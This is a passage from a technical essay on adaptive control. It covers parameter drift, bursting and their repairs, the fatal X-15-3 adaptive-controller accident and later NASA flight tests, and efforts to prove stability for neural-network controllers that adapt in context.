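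The system can also become unstable without a disturbance. In a simulation, the command was a constant plus a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles a second. At that frequency the loop's response lags by half a cycle, so feedback meant to oppose the motion reinforces it. The system became unstable while both gains were still well inside the stable range given by a linearised analysis. A similar command at 8 radians per second caused no instability, although a disturbance at that frequency did, through drift.

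Both failures come from the same calculation. The update rule multiplies the error by another signal and integrates the product over time. If the error contains A sin(ωt + φ) and the other signal contains C sin(ωt), the product has a constant part, (AC/2)cos φ, whose integral grows without limit. Rohrs and colleagues call this an infinite gain because the ratio of output to input has no finite bound. One suggested fix was to filter out high frequencies, but they reported that filtering the plant's output made no fundamental difference and that filtering the error only lowered the dangerous frequency.

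The classic proofs remained valid because the example violates their assumption that the relative degree is known. Rohrs and colleagues replied that every physical plant violates this assumption, because it has some unmodelled fast dynamics, and that every plant is also subject to disturbances. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence.

### Learning requires movement

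The gain drifts because the data don't settle what it should be. The condition under which they do is called persistent excitation. Collect the signals that multiply the unknown parameters into a vector φ. It is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T and α such that, for every time t,

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI, integrating from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix. In every window of length T, in other words, the signals vary enough in every direction for each unknown to leave its own trace. One constant signal can identify one unknown number but not two. In the toy example φ is just x, and the controller's whole purpose is to drive x to zero, so the better it works the less there is to learn from.

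Annaswamy and Fradkov report that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for the parameters to converge to their true values in the standard settings. Good tracking doesn't require it. They count this as a strength, because the controller can behave well before it has learned anything. Excitation also gives some protection against disturbances: if it is strong enough compared with the largest disturbance, every signal stays bounded under the unmodified update rule. (The toy rule can't benefit, since it only ever raises k. Rules that follow a changing reference adjust their parameters in both directions.)

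To get excitation, though, the robot has to move more than its task requires. Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 as dual control, where a good action has to probe the plant and also be cautious with it. Some robots now address the conflict by making probing movements before a task, but a robot that is holding a tray level can't keep shaking it to update its estimates.

Without enough excitation, disturbances can carry the parameters into a region where the loop is unstable. The error then jumps. The jump itself is rich in information, so the parameters move back and the loop calms down, until the drift begins again. This is bursting. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, reduces it to two lines. In discrete time, and with the letters changed to avoid a clash, the plant is

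y′ = θ₀y + u + c

and the controller applies u = −θ̂y + r, where r is the target and θ̂ the current estimate of θ₀. The designer has left out the constant push c. The system can settle with y exactly equal to r and the estimate wrong by c/r. With θ₀ = 1.5, r = 1 and c = 0.9, the estimate is 2.4 and the output is perfect.

With Åström's estimator settings, linearising about this resting point shows that it is stable for positive c up to about 0.95 and unstable above that. In his simulation of an unstable case, the output repeatedly leaves the resting point in a burst and then returns. It returns because c has little effect when y is large, so the data from a burst move the estimate towards θ₀.

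Åström also shows that noise can cause bursts without any such instability, because the adaptation rule feeds sensor noise into the controller's coefficients. In the simplest model, large excursions are much more common than under a normal distribution. Above a certain noise level their variance is infinite, so a safety limit on the average squared error would be meaningless.

Could a cleverer update rule avoid bursting altogether? Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves that for a wide class of estimators the answer is no. Suppose the measured output is

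y = wᵀθ* + d

where w holds the known signals, θ* the true parameters and d a disturbance. Choose some wrong parameters θ₀. If the signals are weak, a tiny disturbance d = wᵀ(θ₀ − θ*) is enough to produce exactly the data that an undisturbed plant with parameters θ₀ would have produced. Any estimator that converges to the truth on clean, varied data must then converge to θ₀. When w later becomes large in the direction where θ₀ and θ* differ, the error jumps to roughly the size of w times the distance between them.

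The size of this worst burst depends on how strong the signals can become and how wrong the permitted parameters can be, and a smaller disturbance doesn't reduce it. A slow change in the plant during a quiet period can cause the same bursting, because the change doesn't show up in the data. Tsakalis chose the disturbances to mislead the estimator, so the result shows what can happen but not how often. Such bursts are hard to prevent by improving the estimator, because the result depends on what the data contain and hardly at all on how the estimator processes them. Annaswamy and Fradkov expect a trained neural-network controller to be highly prone to bursting after an unforeseen change in the plant, and they describe analyzing that case as an open problem.

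### The repairs and what they cost

In the toy loop with two lags, k − a must stay below 15.2. Most of the repairs limit the gain to keep k − a below this value, and each requires the designer to know something the original proof didn't need.

A dead zone switches off adaptation while the error is small. Suppose the gain k stops rising whenever the error x is below 0.25. With a = γ = d = 1, k stops at 5 after about 21 seconds, and the error stays at 0.25. The designer has to know roughly how large the disturbance is to choose the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the gain would have to reach 21 before it stopped rising, and the loop would go unstable first. A threshold set for the worst disturbance also leaves an error even when there is no disturbance.

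Leakage adds a term that continually pulls the gain back down:

dk/dt = γx² − σk

With σ = 0.01 and the same disturbance, k levels off at about 5.3 and x at 0.23. This requires less advance knowledge, although a leak below about 0.0003 would be too weak to keep this loop stable. The drawback appears when the disturbance goes away. The gain leaks down below a, even though the loop still needs it, and the error that the controller had removed returns. In the version without lags, starting from x = 1 and k = 0, the gain first brings x close to zero and then decays for about three and a half minutes, after which x jumps to about 0.7. Real noise would make this burst earlier and smaller. The bursts gradually shrink, and x ends at a permanent error of 0.1, whereas the unrepaired rule would have taken it to zero.

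Projection keeps the parameter inside a range chosen in advance. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that with projection every signal stays bounded, for any bounded command, on a class of plants that includes the one Rohrs and colleagues used. The designer must know a bound on the size of a and enough about the neglected dynamics to choose the limit. For two lags of 0.1 seconds, the paper's formula gives 15.2 when a = 1, which agrees with the calculation above. If a may be anything between −2 and 2, the limit on k must lie between 2 and 12.8. If a might be as large as 5, no fixed gain would stabilise the loop, so no safe limit exists.

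That condition requires that a controller fixed at the limit would stabilise every plant in the range. A designer who knows this much about the toy plant could set k = 5, switch off the adaptation and still have a stable loop, so adaptation isn't needed for stability in this setting. It can bring the plant closer to the response the engineer wanted, but the theorem guarantees only that the error stays bounded, not that the bound is small. The equations also include no outside disturbance.

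Normalisation divides the adjustment by the size of the signals, for instance

dk/dt = γx²/(1 + x²)

so that a large signal can't throw the parameters far in an instant. It does almost nothing about drift, because during the drift x is small and the divisor is close to 1, and the toy loop would still fail after about 20 minutes. Engineers therefore combine it with another repair. It costs speed when speed matters most. If the toy plant without lags or a disturbance starts at x = 10 with k = 0, the original rule lets the error peak at 10.05 and the normalised one lets it reach 16.5.

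Tsakalis compared several repairs in simulation. The plant had a disturbance of at most 0.5, and the commands alternated between long quiet spells, in which the parameters drifted, and short active spells with large movements. With projection alone, large bursts occurred at the start of every active spell, because the permitted parameter range included unstable controllers. A dead zone reduced the bursts considerably but left an error close to 2 during the active spells.

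The best results came from a method that narrows the permitted parameter range during operation by ruling out values inconsistent with the measurements and the assumed limit on the disturbance. It kept later bursts small and let the error go to zero when the disturbance stopped. But its initial response was much like that of plain projection, because the data had not yet ruled out many values. In a second test that began without a large burst, the method was left with a much wider range, so it needed data from a large burst to rule out some of the dangerous values. If the assumed limit on the disturbance is wrong, the measurements can contradict each other and the method has to restart.

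These guarantees against bursts apply to plants whose parameters stay constant. Tsakalis shows that a dead zone gives no comparable protection when the parameters drift. The narrowing method has no such guarantee in that case either. This is a drawback because a changing plant is one of the main reasons to use an adaptive controller.

### L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control starts from the conflict between fast adaptation and robustness. Banerjee (2019), in *L1 Adaptive Controller*, describes a version for hypersonic vehicles. A conventional controller does most of the work. Beside it runs a predictor, a model of how the vehicle should be moving, and at every sampling step the system calculates what unknown push would explain the difference between the prediction and the measurement. It then commands the opposite of that push, but only after passing the command through a low-pass filter:

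C(s) = ω/(s + ω)

The filter lets through corrections slower than about ω and weakens faster ones. The estimate can therefore change as quickly as the computer allows without the controller sending the motors commands at frequencies where the model can't be trusted. The filters that Rohrs and colleagues rejected acted instead on the plant's output or on the error. Banerjee lists several advantages, including guaranteed tolerance of some time delay and guaranteed behaviour during the transient, neither of which needs persistent excitation.

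The guarantees depend on five assumptions. The unknown forces must be bounded when the vehicle is at its reference state, and they must not change too steeply as the state changes. The unmodelled dynamics must be stable. The designer must know the sign of each input's effect and a range for its strength. Finally, the plant's zeros must be stable, which Banerjee explains as the plant first responding to a command in the same direction as its final response. Banerjee's modification removes the need for stable zeros but performs slightly worse.

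In general, the filter prevents the controller from correcting disturbances faster than ω. A higher ω lets the controller correct more of them but makes it less robust.

This version avoids the slow drift of the toy loop because it recalculates its estimate from the latest prediction error and keeps no running total of past products. For the same reason, it is only weakly adaptive. If the predictor's model is constant, the predictor, the estimate and the filter are all linear operations with fixed coefficients. The controller then has memory but never changes how it responds, much like a conventional controller that estimates disturbances and cancels them. That probably makes it easier to analyse, and also less like a robot that has to work out what kind of object it is holding.

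### Did the example discredit adaptive control?

Anderson writes that the Rohrs counterexample, which Hussain and colleagues call infamous, "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms", and treats it as one of several failures that have both an explanation and a remedy. In this view, the example violated an assumption of the theory, and engineers fixed the theory by replacing that assumption with a better one.

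The 1983 text by Rohrs and colleagues is harsh but somewhat narrower than its reputation. They concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious alternatives to other methods unless someone fixed how they reacted to disturbances and lasting errors. That claim has held up well. Later repairs either changed the update rule or required signals strong enough to outweigh the disturbance, and neither would have been necessary if the original guarantees had been adequate.

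That claim goes too far for adaptive control in general, and the theorem of Hussain and colleagues is a direct counterexample for one class of plants. But the assumptions were not the only thing at fault, because a theorem that assumes something false of every machine ever built guarantees very little about safety. Practitioners also had other reasons for caution, including the fatal 1967 crash of an X-15 rocket plane that flew with an adaptive controller. The replacement assumptions are better mainly because an engineer can check them. An engineer can measure how slowly a real arm's motors respond and put a limit on how heavy its load will be, but nobody can establish the arm's exact relative degree.

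## What happened when adaptive controllers were flown?

The X-15 was a single-seat rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at an altitude of about 14 km. It could then pass Mach 6 and climb above 100 km, where its tail surfaces had almost no air to push against, before gliding home. The free flight took about twelve minutes. Such rapid changes in speed and air density severely test an adaptive controller, so the US Air Force paid for one, the Honeywell MH-96, to fly in the third aircraft, X-15-3. The controllers in the other two aircraft didn't adapt.

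### How the MH-96 set its gain

The MH-96 compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the rate a reference model computed from the pilot's stick movement. It moved the tail surfaces by the difference multiplied by a gain k, which was separate for each axis. In thin air a surface must move a long way to have much effect, so k should be high, but the same k would make the control loop unstable in dense air.

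The designers wanted to avoid measuring the air. They let k rise until the loop began to oscillate slightly, and fall if the oscillation grew too large. In simplified form,

dk/dt = c · (r − |F(u)|)

where u is the signal to the actuators, F is a filter that passes only frequencies near that of the oscillation, r is the permitted amplitude and c is a positive constant.

The rule works only if F(u) contains the oscillation and little else. Thompson and Welsh (1970), in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe two ways the rule failed. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements contain some of the same frequencies as the oscillation, so they could reduce k even when the loop was far from instability. Large, slow signals could also saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, and k then rose past the stable limit.

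A low k did little harm within the atmosphere, because the aircraft still handled acceptably at the minimum setting. The maximum was more dangerous, because thin air required a k far too high for dense air and no single upper limit could suit the whole flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights when k was too high.

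### The last flight of X-15-3

Major Michael Adams took off under the B-52's wing on 15 November 1967. A minute after release, at about 27 km, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc. According to NASA (2015), the motor was an off-the-shelf part that had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and the designers didn't know it contained a high-voltage component. The arcing put noise into the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.

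Thompson and Welsh had the recorded flight data, which show that the noise repeatedly drove k down. This would hardly have mattered lower in the atmosphere, but above most of the air the X-15 steered with small rockets. To save fuel, the MH-96 switched them on when k rose above 90% of its maximum and off when it fell below 60%, because the engineers took a high k as a sign of thin air. Because the noise held k down, the rockets stayed off for most of the arc through space, and nothing in the cockpit showed this.

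The engineers had seen a version of this problem during development, when a sharp stick movement at altitude could switch off the rockets. NASA's 1971 report describes how they filtered out the slow part of the pilot's inputs and changed the switching so that brief dips in k wouldn't turn the rockets off. Those changes didn't protect against electrical noise that lasted for minutes. The fault was also hard to notice because it came and went, and each time Adams was due to make a planned manoeuvre, the rockets had just come back on and the aircraft responded.

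According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, the nose had begun to drift to the right during an earlier manoeuvre. Just after the top of the climb, Adams switched to a separate stick that controlled the rockets directly, but he apparently misread his display and turned the nose further from the direction of flight. The ground controller told him he was in "real good shape", and thirty-six seconds later Adams reported a spin.

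The aircraft had entered the spin at about 70 km, travelling sideways at nearly Mach 5. It came out at about 37 km, upside down in a steep dive. During the spin, the large commands and fast rotation had kept the gain-setting circuit from detecting the small oscillation, so every gain had risen to its maximum. The gains needed to fall as the air thickened, but they stayed high. Seven seconds after the spin ended, the pitch loop became unstable. The tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, completing a cycle about every 1.5 seconds. They also controlled roll, so Adams lost effective control of both axes. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up, and he was killed.

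The gain was therefore wrong twice on the same flight. It was too low in space, where it disabled the rockets, and too high on the way down, where it made the tail oscillate. The second error, like the toy arm's, came from stale memory, because the spin had set k to a value that was wrong for the dive.

### Competing explanations

Thompson and Welsh thought adaptation was only partly to blame. They thought faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final loss of control. But they wrote that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", because in theory it should have worked despite such practical limits. They traced both the disabled rockets and the uncorrected high gain to the gain-setting circuit.

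Four decades later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, put much more of the blame on the controller. They simulated the flight, modeling the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. With a reconstructed MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top and spun. They attribute the loss of the aircraft to gains that couldn't compensate for the change in the aircraft's behavior, and to a design with no proof of stability.

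Dydek and colleagues then gave the same damaged aircraft a modern controller. It combined fixed gains, designed for ten points along the planned trajectory, with an adaptive part whose stability proof accounted for actuator limits. The damaged aircraft completed the flight almost as well as an undamaged one. They concluded that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller.

The simulation can't support that conclusion. It uses an assumed fault that differs from the depressed gains and disabled rockets in Thompson and Welsh's account of the recorded data. The simulated aircraft has no steering rockets, so it leaves out the first way in which the gain did harm. An automatic controller also replaces the pilot, so the simulation can't include a pilot misreading a display. Dydek and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce the recovery from the spin. Their replacement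 controller also had more measurements and a better fixed controller than the MH-96, so its success can't be credited to the adaptive rule alone. The abstract of the journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more careful and presents the work as an examination of "how and what if" scenarios.

NASA re-examined the accident in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014). Barshi and two other contributors concluded that the underlying cause was that management did not require environmental tests of the experiment. They identified the immediate cause as the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to alert Adams to the malfunctions. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble.

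Barshi and colleagues list the MH-96 among the factors contributing to the accident because it was known to be prone to oscillation near maximum gain and its design let a fault in the controller interfere with the pilot's control. Another factor was the main attitude display, which had a normal mode and a rarely used precision mode. Adams's corrections make sense if he was misreading the precision mode as the normal one. His workload was extremely high, and he forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he changed sticks. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. The original accident board had suspected vertigo, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the boost or the experimental manoeuvres.

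A companion paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), likewise attributes the loss to interacting failures in power, control and instruments, which affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion. Orr also analysed the oscillation with describing functions, a classical method that approximates a nonlinear part, such as an actuator at its top speed, by its response to a sine wave. Engineers can then calculate when an oscillation will sustain itself. In NASA's 2015 article, Orr says designers who relied only on simulation might not have found this case.

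NASA's account fits the recorded flight better. But "contributing factor" understates the MH-96's role, since Barshi and colleagues also conclude that the oscillation it induced produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. The accounts differ partly over which event to call the cause. Both groups also had a professional interest in the answer, since Dydek and colleagues were designing adaptive controllers and NASA was preparing to put one on a new rocket.

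### The other 64 flights

X-15-3's earlier record was good. According to NASA's 1971 report, only two lasting failures affected the controller's performance in the programme's 65 flights. Technicians once coated one side of the tail with about half an inch of heat-resistant material, and the handling didn't noticeably change. In a simulator, the MH-96 controller kept the aircraft flyable even when engineers altered the aerodynamics enough to make it impossible to control unaided.

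Pilots rated X-15-3 about the same as the other two aircraft in most phases of flight. They preferred it in space and on re-entry, where its high gain damped oscillations earlier. Some of the features they liked, such as automatic attitude hold, didn't depend on adaptation. Thompson and Welsh doubted that ordinary aircraft needed an adaptive controller, because fixed gains had worked so well.

The accident record is too small to show whether X-15-3 was more dangerous. If all 199 flights had carried the same risk, a single fatal loss would have had about a one in three chance of involving the adaptive aircraft. With one loss in 65 flights, the 95% confidence interval for its true loss rate is 0.04% to about 8% per flight.

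### Learn-to-Fly

NASA's Learn-to-Fly project tested a harder task, flying an aircraft while its aerodynamics were still being estimated. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2021) describes tests in which a small unmanned aeroplane updated its aerodynamic model five times a second. A main controller used that model, and an L1 adaptive controller corrected for the model's errors.

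The engineers made the first model badly wrong by adding a hidden feedback loop that moved the left elevator to destabilise the aircraft in pitch. The controller could not command that elevator or measure its movement. In the more severe of two such flights, the aircraft pitched up and down a couple of times, then settled within a few seconds and followed its route. The human safety pilot could barely control the same aircraft, even with the stick at or near its limits.

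In a third flight, the engineers used feedback to degrade the roll axis. They intended a roll error to double every half second, but the feedback only removed the aircraft's natural tendency to settle. Errors were again large at first, and then the aircraft recovered.

Snyder and colleagues say they couldn't verify that switching between models was stable at the rate used in flight. For the range of conditions considered, the proof required at least 2.15 seconds between updates, and the aircraft updated every 0.2 seconds. They note that this condition is conservative and that the model soon stopped changing. They also never flew the destabilised aircraft without the adaptive part, because they considered it too risky. The flights therefore show that the aircraft recovered with the adaptive part running, but not how much that part contributed.

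Learning and control conflicted here too. The engineers added small test movements to the commands to give the computer data to learn from, and in simulation they found that suppressing disturbances too well made the aerodynamics harder to identify. The early pitching was tolerable because the aircraft was high up with nobody aboard, and a remote pilot could take over at any time.

### The Space Launch System

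The Space Launch System is the NASA rocket built to carry astronauts in the Orion capsule. According to *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, the rocket's designers considered adaptation because the fixed controller met every stability criterion, but with little margin.

The adaptive part multiplies the fixed controller's overall gain by a factor that stays within preset limits. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Control of NASA's Space Launch System* (2019), the response becomes stronger when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude and weaker when the commands contain oscillations from bending, sloshing fuel or the actuators. The second adjustment resembles the MH-96's, and NASA's 2015 article acknowledges the MH-96's influence. But the MH-96 was designed to run close to instability all the time, whereas the rocket has a well-tuned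 fixed controller that the adaptive part is meant to help in extreme conditions.

In 2013, NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet, which flew more than 100 trajectories made to resemble the rocket's. Some flights covered failures too dangerous to create on a real launch. VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues used the algorithm to suppress an unstable vibration in the jet's structure (*In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode*).

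The adaptive part first flew on the rocket itself in November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. *NASA flight software for SLS navigates through clean first launch* (Sloss, 2023) reports that early reviews found no software or hardware faults in the eight-minute climb to orbit. This is good evidence that the adaptive part didn't disrupt a normal launch. But the adaptive part has little to correct in a normal launch, so the flight is poor evidence that it would save an abnormal one.

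### What made a design trustworthy

With so few flights, the evidence is useful mainly for understanding how adaptive controllers can fail. A single accident can prove that a failure is possible, and the X-15-3 accident was unusually instructive because instruments had recorded the gain, so engineers could see when it was wrong. A few successful flights can't establish that the accident rate is low, particularly when the test team chose the conditions and had a pilot ready to intervene.

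NASA had reasons to trust the later designs before they flew. On the Space Launch System, engineers could check the fixed controller by itself, then check how the permitted gain changes would affect its stability margins. Learn-to-Fly had much more freedom to adapt, but only on a small unmanned aircraft with a safety pilot. X-15-3 also had a fallback, since Adams could disengage the MH-96 or lower its gain by hand, but he had to recognise the problem during a violent dive, with no warning that the gain was wrong. The limits on the Space Launch System's adaptive controller, by contrast, apply even if nobody notices a fault.

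Many learned robot controllers have no comparable fixed controller to fall back on. The loaded robot in *RMA*, for instance, didn't walk forward without its adaptation module. A programmer could easily limit how far that module can change its eight numbers, but nobody has shown which limits would keep the robot stable.

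## Can a stability proof cover a network that adapts in context?

When a robot has no fixed controller to fall back on, a stability proof has to cover the trained network itself, including its memory. The Lyapunov proof for one unknown gain doesn't extend to that case, because it relied on the engineer choosing V first and then choosing the update rule γx² so that the unknown terms in dV/dt would cancel. In a trained network, the update rule g already exists before anyone looks for a V. It is only implicit in the weights, and because g is trained to earn reward or imitate an expert, nothing in training makes those terms cancel.

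So someone has to find a V that fits an existing g. If the closed loop really is exponentially stable, such a V must exist, but knowing this gives little help in finding it. The memory term in the one-gain proof was the squared distance from k*, a gain that would work, but a hidden vector of a thousand numbers has no obvious equivalent of k*. Any proposed V must also decrease at every state, with every memory, for every plant the robot might meet. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) constructs candidate functions for learned policies and reports that formally verifying them remains computationally hard.

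A tempting shortcut is to freeze the memory at each value it might take, prove the robot stable with each of these frozen controllers, and conclude that the adapting robot is stable too. This fails even for very simple systems. Take two errors, p and q. With memory A,

p′ = 0.5p + 2q

q′ = 0.5q

and with memory B,

p′ = 0.5p

q′ = 2p + 0.5q

Both errors shrink toward zero if the memory stays fixed at A or at B, but they grow about 4.5-fold every two steps if the memory alternates between A and B at every step.

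Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, address this danger for neural controllers that a program updates during operation. They limit each controller's gain, roughly how large its output can be relative to its input, and derive conditions under which the loop stays stable after any number of updates, whether these happen on a schedule or when the state meets a trigger. A network that adapts in context changes its memory at every step, and ordinary training doesn't impose such conditions on those changes.

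### Deriving the update from the proof

One way round the problem is to restore the classical order and let the proof dictate how the network changes. Akbari, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, do this for a plant of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u + noise

where f is unknown and B, the effect of the commands, is known. A transformer reads the last few steps and estimates the unknown forces, and the controller commands the opposite. With e as the tracking error, θ as the transformer's weights and θ* as the best weights available, the Lyapunov function is

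V = |e|²/2 + |θ − θ*|²/(2γ)

This is the V of the one-gain proof, with a long list of weights in place of k. The update rule follows from it:

dθ/dt = γ(Jᵀe − σθ)

J measures how the transformer's output changes with each weight. The term Jᵀe cancels the leading unknown part of dV/dt, as γx² did. The rule also includes two of the classical repairs, leakage (the term σθ) and projection.

The cancellation is incomplete. A transformer's output isn't linear in its weights, no setting of the weights matches the unknown forces exactly, and the noise never stops. The theorem therefore gives a probability. Let z combine the tracking error and the weight error. Then

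P(|z(s)| ≤ √(λ/α₁) for all s ≥ t) ≥ 1 − ϑ

ϑ = V₀/m + (V₀/λ)·exp(−bt/α₂) + α₂c/(bλ)

V₀ is the starting value of V, m is the value of V at the edge of the region where the approximations hold, b is a convergence rate, and c combines the noise, the approximation error and the effect of the leakage. The constants α₁ and α₂ convert between V and |z|². The engineer may choose any λ between α₂c/b and m.

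The first term of ϑ is the risk from starting too near the edge, which does not decrease over time. The second term shrinks with time, and the third is the continuing risk from noise and approximation error. At the smallest permitted λ, the third term equals 1, so the guaranteed probability is zero. Reducing that term to 1% requires a λ one hundred times larger, which makes the guaranteed radius ten times wider.

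Akbari and colleagues tested the controller on a quadrotor that flew a 15 m long figure of eight outdoors for four minutes. The weights started near zero, with no prior training. The error peaked at about 1.5 m and settled within about ten seconds. Its root mean square over the whole flight was 22 cm.

The paper doesn't give a value of ϑ for the flight, but its settings imply a minimum radius. The rate b must be less than half the leakage coefficient of 10⁻⁶. With the weights limited to a norm of 10, c is at least 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the adaptation rate of 0.02 makes α₂ equal to 50 and α₁ equal to 0.5. So λ must exceed 5,000 and the radius must exceed 100, even with no noise and a perfect approximation. The weight error can contribute at most 20 to that radius, so the bound allows a tracking error of nearly 100 m. The second term of ϑ would take more than three years to fall by a factor of e. The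 good flight is evidence that the controller works, but this theorem doesn't explain why it works so well. That evidence is also limited, because an ordinary autopilot carried out the transformer's velocity commands and the paper reports no comparison flight without the transformer.

The weights changed throughout the flight, so the controller was not adapting in context with frozen weights. In the extended state, θ is a hidden state with an update rule derived by hand, and that rule makes the proof possible. The theorem can't apply to a pretrained robot policy unless the policy's own way of adapting is replaced.

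The assumptions also exclude many robots, because the controller has to invert B, which requires at least as many independent commands as state variables. A cart balancing a pole has four state variables (two positions and two speeds) but only one motor, so the proof does not cover it.

### A Lyapunov function that adapts too

Jena, Li and Xie (2025), in *LILAD*, keep the weights fixed and let the Lyapunov function change with the context. They train two transformers. Both receive a context C made of example transitions from one system, each consisting of a state and the state that followed it. One transformer predicts the next state, G(x | C), and the other outputs a value V(x | C). Training penalises the pair whenever V fails to shrink by a set factor β, less than 1, over a predicted step:

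V(G(x | C) | C) ≤ βV(x | C)

After training, most samples satisfy this inequality, but a guarantee requires all of them to. So the software checks each prediction as it is made and multiplies any that fails by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that makes V decrease enough. Such a factor always exists because V is continuous and is zero at the origin, so shrinking the prediction towards the origin eventually makes V small enough.

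Suppose V = x² and β = 0.9, and the model predicts that an error of 1 will grow to 1.2. The prediction fails the test because V would be 1.44, above the limit of 0.9. The software then multiplies the prediction by 0.79, which reduces the predicted error to 0.95.

If the true error does grow to 1.2, the correction has replaced an accurate warning with a false prediction of stability. Jena and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every real system in the family is already exponentially stable. Under that assumption, any prediction the correction changes must have been wrong, and the correction seems to help. On a simulated pendulum with unknown length, damping and gravity, the mean prediction error was 0.004, against 0.018 for a transformer that adapted in context without the stability mechanism. On a heat-diffusion problem with 100 state variables, it was 0.060 against 6.354. On a network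 of microgrids, the two methods were about equal.

LILAD certifies a model's predictions but doesn't yet control anything. Its equations have no term for a command, and Jena and colleagues list adaptive control as future work. That step looks hard because the inequality compares two values of V under the same context. A robot's context changes at every step, so each step would bring a new V. Even if each V decreases over its own step, no single function has to decrease over the whole run, which is the alternating-memory problem again.

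### Recurrent policies built to be stable

A designer can also restrict the network before training, so that any weights training might reach have the desired property. The usual property is contraction. A memory is contracting if any two starting values h and k, given the same inputs from then on, approach each other at an exponential rate:

|hₜ − kₜ| ≤ Mαᵗ|h₀ − k₀|, with α less than 1

where M is a fixed constant. For the simple recurrent network

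h′ = tanh(Wh + Uo + d)

it is enough that the largest singular value of the matrix W is below 1. That means multiplying by W shortens every vector. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so the difference between the two memories shrinks at every step. *RNNs of RNNs* (2021) discusses this condition, which researchers call the echo-state condition, along with several others. If the largest singular value is 0.9, any difference falls below 1% of its starting size within 44 steps, or 0.9 seconds at fifty steps a second.

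Contraction is attractive for safety because it limits how long a stale memory can last, but it doesn't limit what the robot does in the meantime. The toy arm's memory was contracting, with α = 0.8, and the hand still rose 9 cm.

The drawback of contraction is that the policy forgets old inputs. *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) proves that a feed-forward network with a finite window of recent inputs can closely approximate a stable recurrent network. A contracting policy can keep estimating friction, since every step brings fresh evidence. But if its inputs showed five minutes ago that a door opens by pulling, and no input since has reflected that, almost all of that information is gone unless α is extremely close to 1.

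Contraction of the memory also isn't enough to make the closed loop stable. The definition assumes both memories receive the same inputs, but in a closed loop different memories soon lead to different inputs. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this through how they connect the network. A fixed base controller already stabilises the plant, and an observer, a model that runs alongside it, predicts each measurement. The network receives only the difference between measurement and prediction, which they call a surprise, and adds a correction to the base controller's command.

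The observer accounts for the network's correction, so if the plant is linear and the model is exact, the correction never causes a prediction error. The errors come only from outside, so the network is not part of any feedback loop, and a contracting network with bounded gain can't destabilise the robot. Barbara and colleagues prove the same for nonlinear plants when the sensors measure the full state without noise. They also give a counterexample showing that contraction can be lost when nonlinear dynamics, partial sensing and disturbances are combined. In it, two runs under the same constant push stay bounded but never converge to each other.

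An unknown payload or mass makes the model wrong, and then the network's corrections do cause surprises. In that case the proof needs a further condition,

μν < 1

where ν limits how large a surprise a correction can cause, and μ limits how large a correction a surprise can cause. If the product is 0.5, for example, a correction of size 1 leads to another of at most 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, and the total never exceeds 2.

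Barbara and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart with a 10 m pole whose mass ranged from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. The constrained network kept the pole stable over the whole range and performed nearly as well as a standard time-invariant controller that knew the mass. They also added an unconstrained recurrent network to the same base controller. With a light pole, it behaved almost the same as the constrained network for the length of a training run and then diverged, so a test no longer than that would not have revealed the failure. When the constrained network received raw measurements instead of surprises, its gain limit had to be lowered from 1.7 to 0.15, and its performance dropped sharply.

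This is the best available answer for a recurrent policy with frozen weights, but it relies on a base controller that stabilises every plant in the range before the network is added. The projection theorem for the classical rules similarly required a fixed gain that would work everywhere. Barbara and colleagues tuned their base controller to stabilise the whole range. The fixed controller provides the stability and the network improves performance, as on the Space Launch System. Nobody has such a base controller for a robot assembling an unfamiliar circuit.

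Some networks may develop stable memories without being constrained to do so. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) found that the hidden states of trained policies settled into repeating cycles and were stable under disturbances. This result covers only the tasks and disturbances tested, so it can suggest where to look for a Lyapunov function but can't replace one.

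### Measuring the distance from an optimal controller

Transformers that read a window of recent history are harder to constrain than recurrent networks, but their architecture doesn't rule out stability. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) constructs one that keeps a linear system as close as desired, at all times, to the path it would follow under the optimal controller for noisy measurements. The proof had to analyse the whole closed loop, because accurate state estimates alone don't ensure that the system will stay close to that path. However, the researchers chose the weights directly, and training might not find similar ones.

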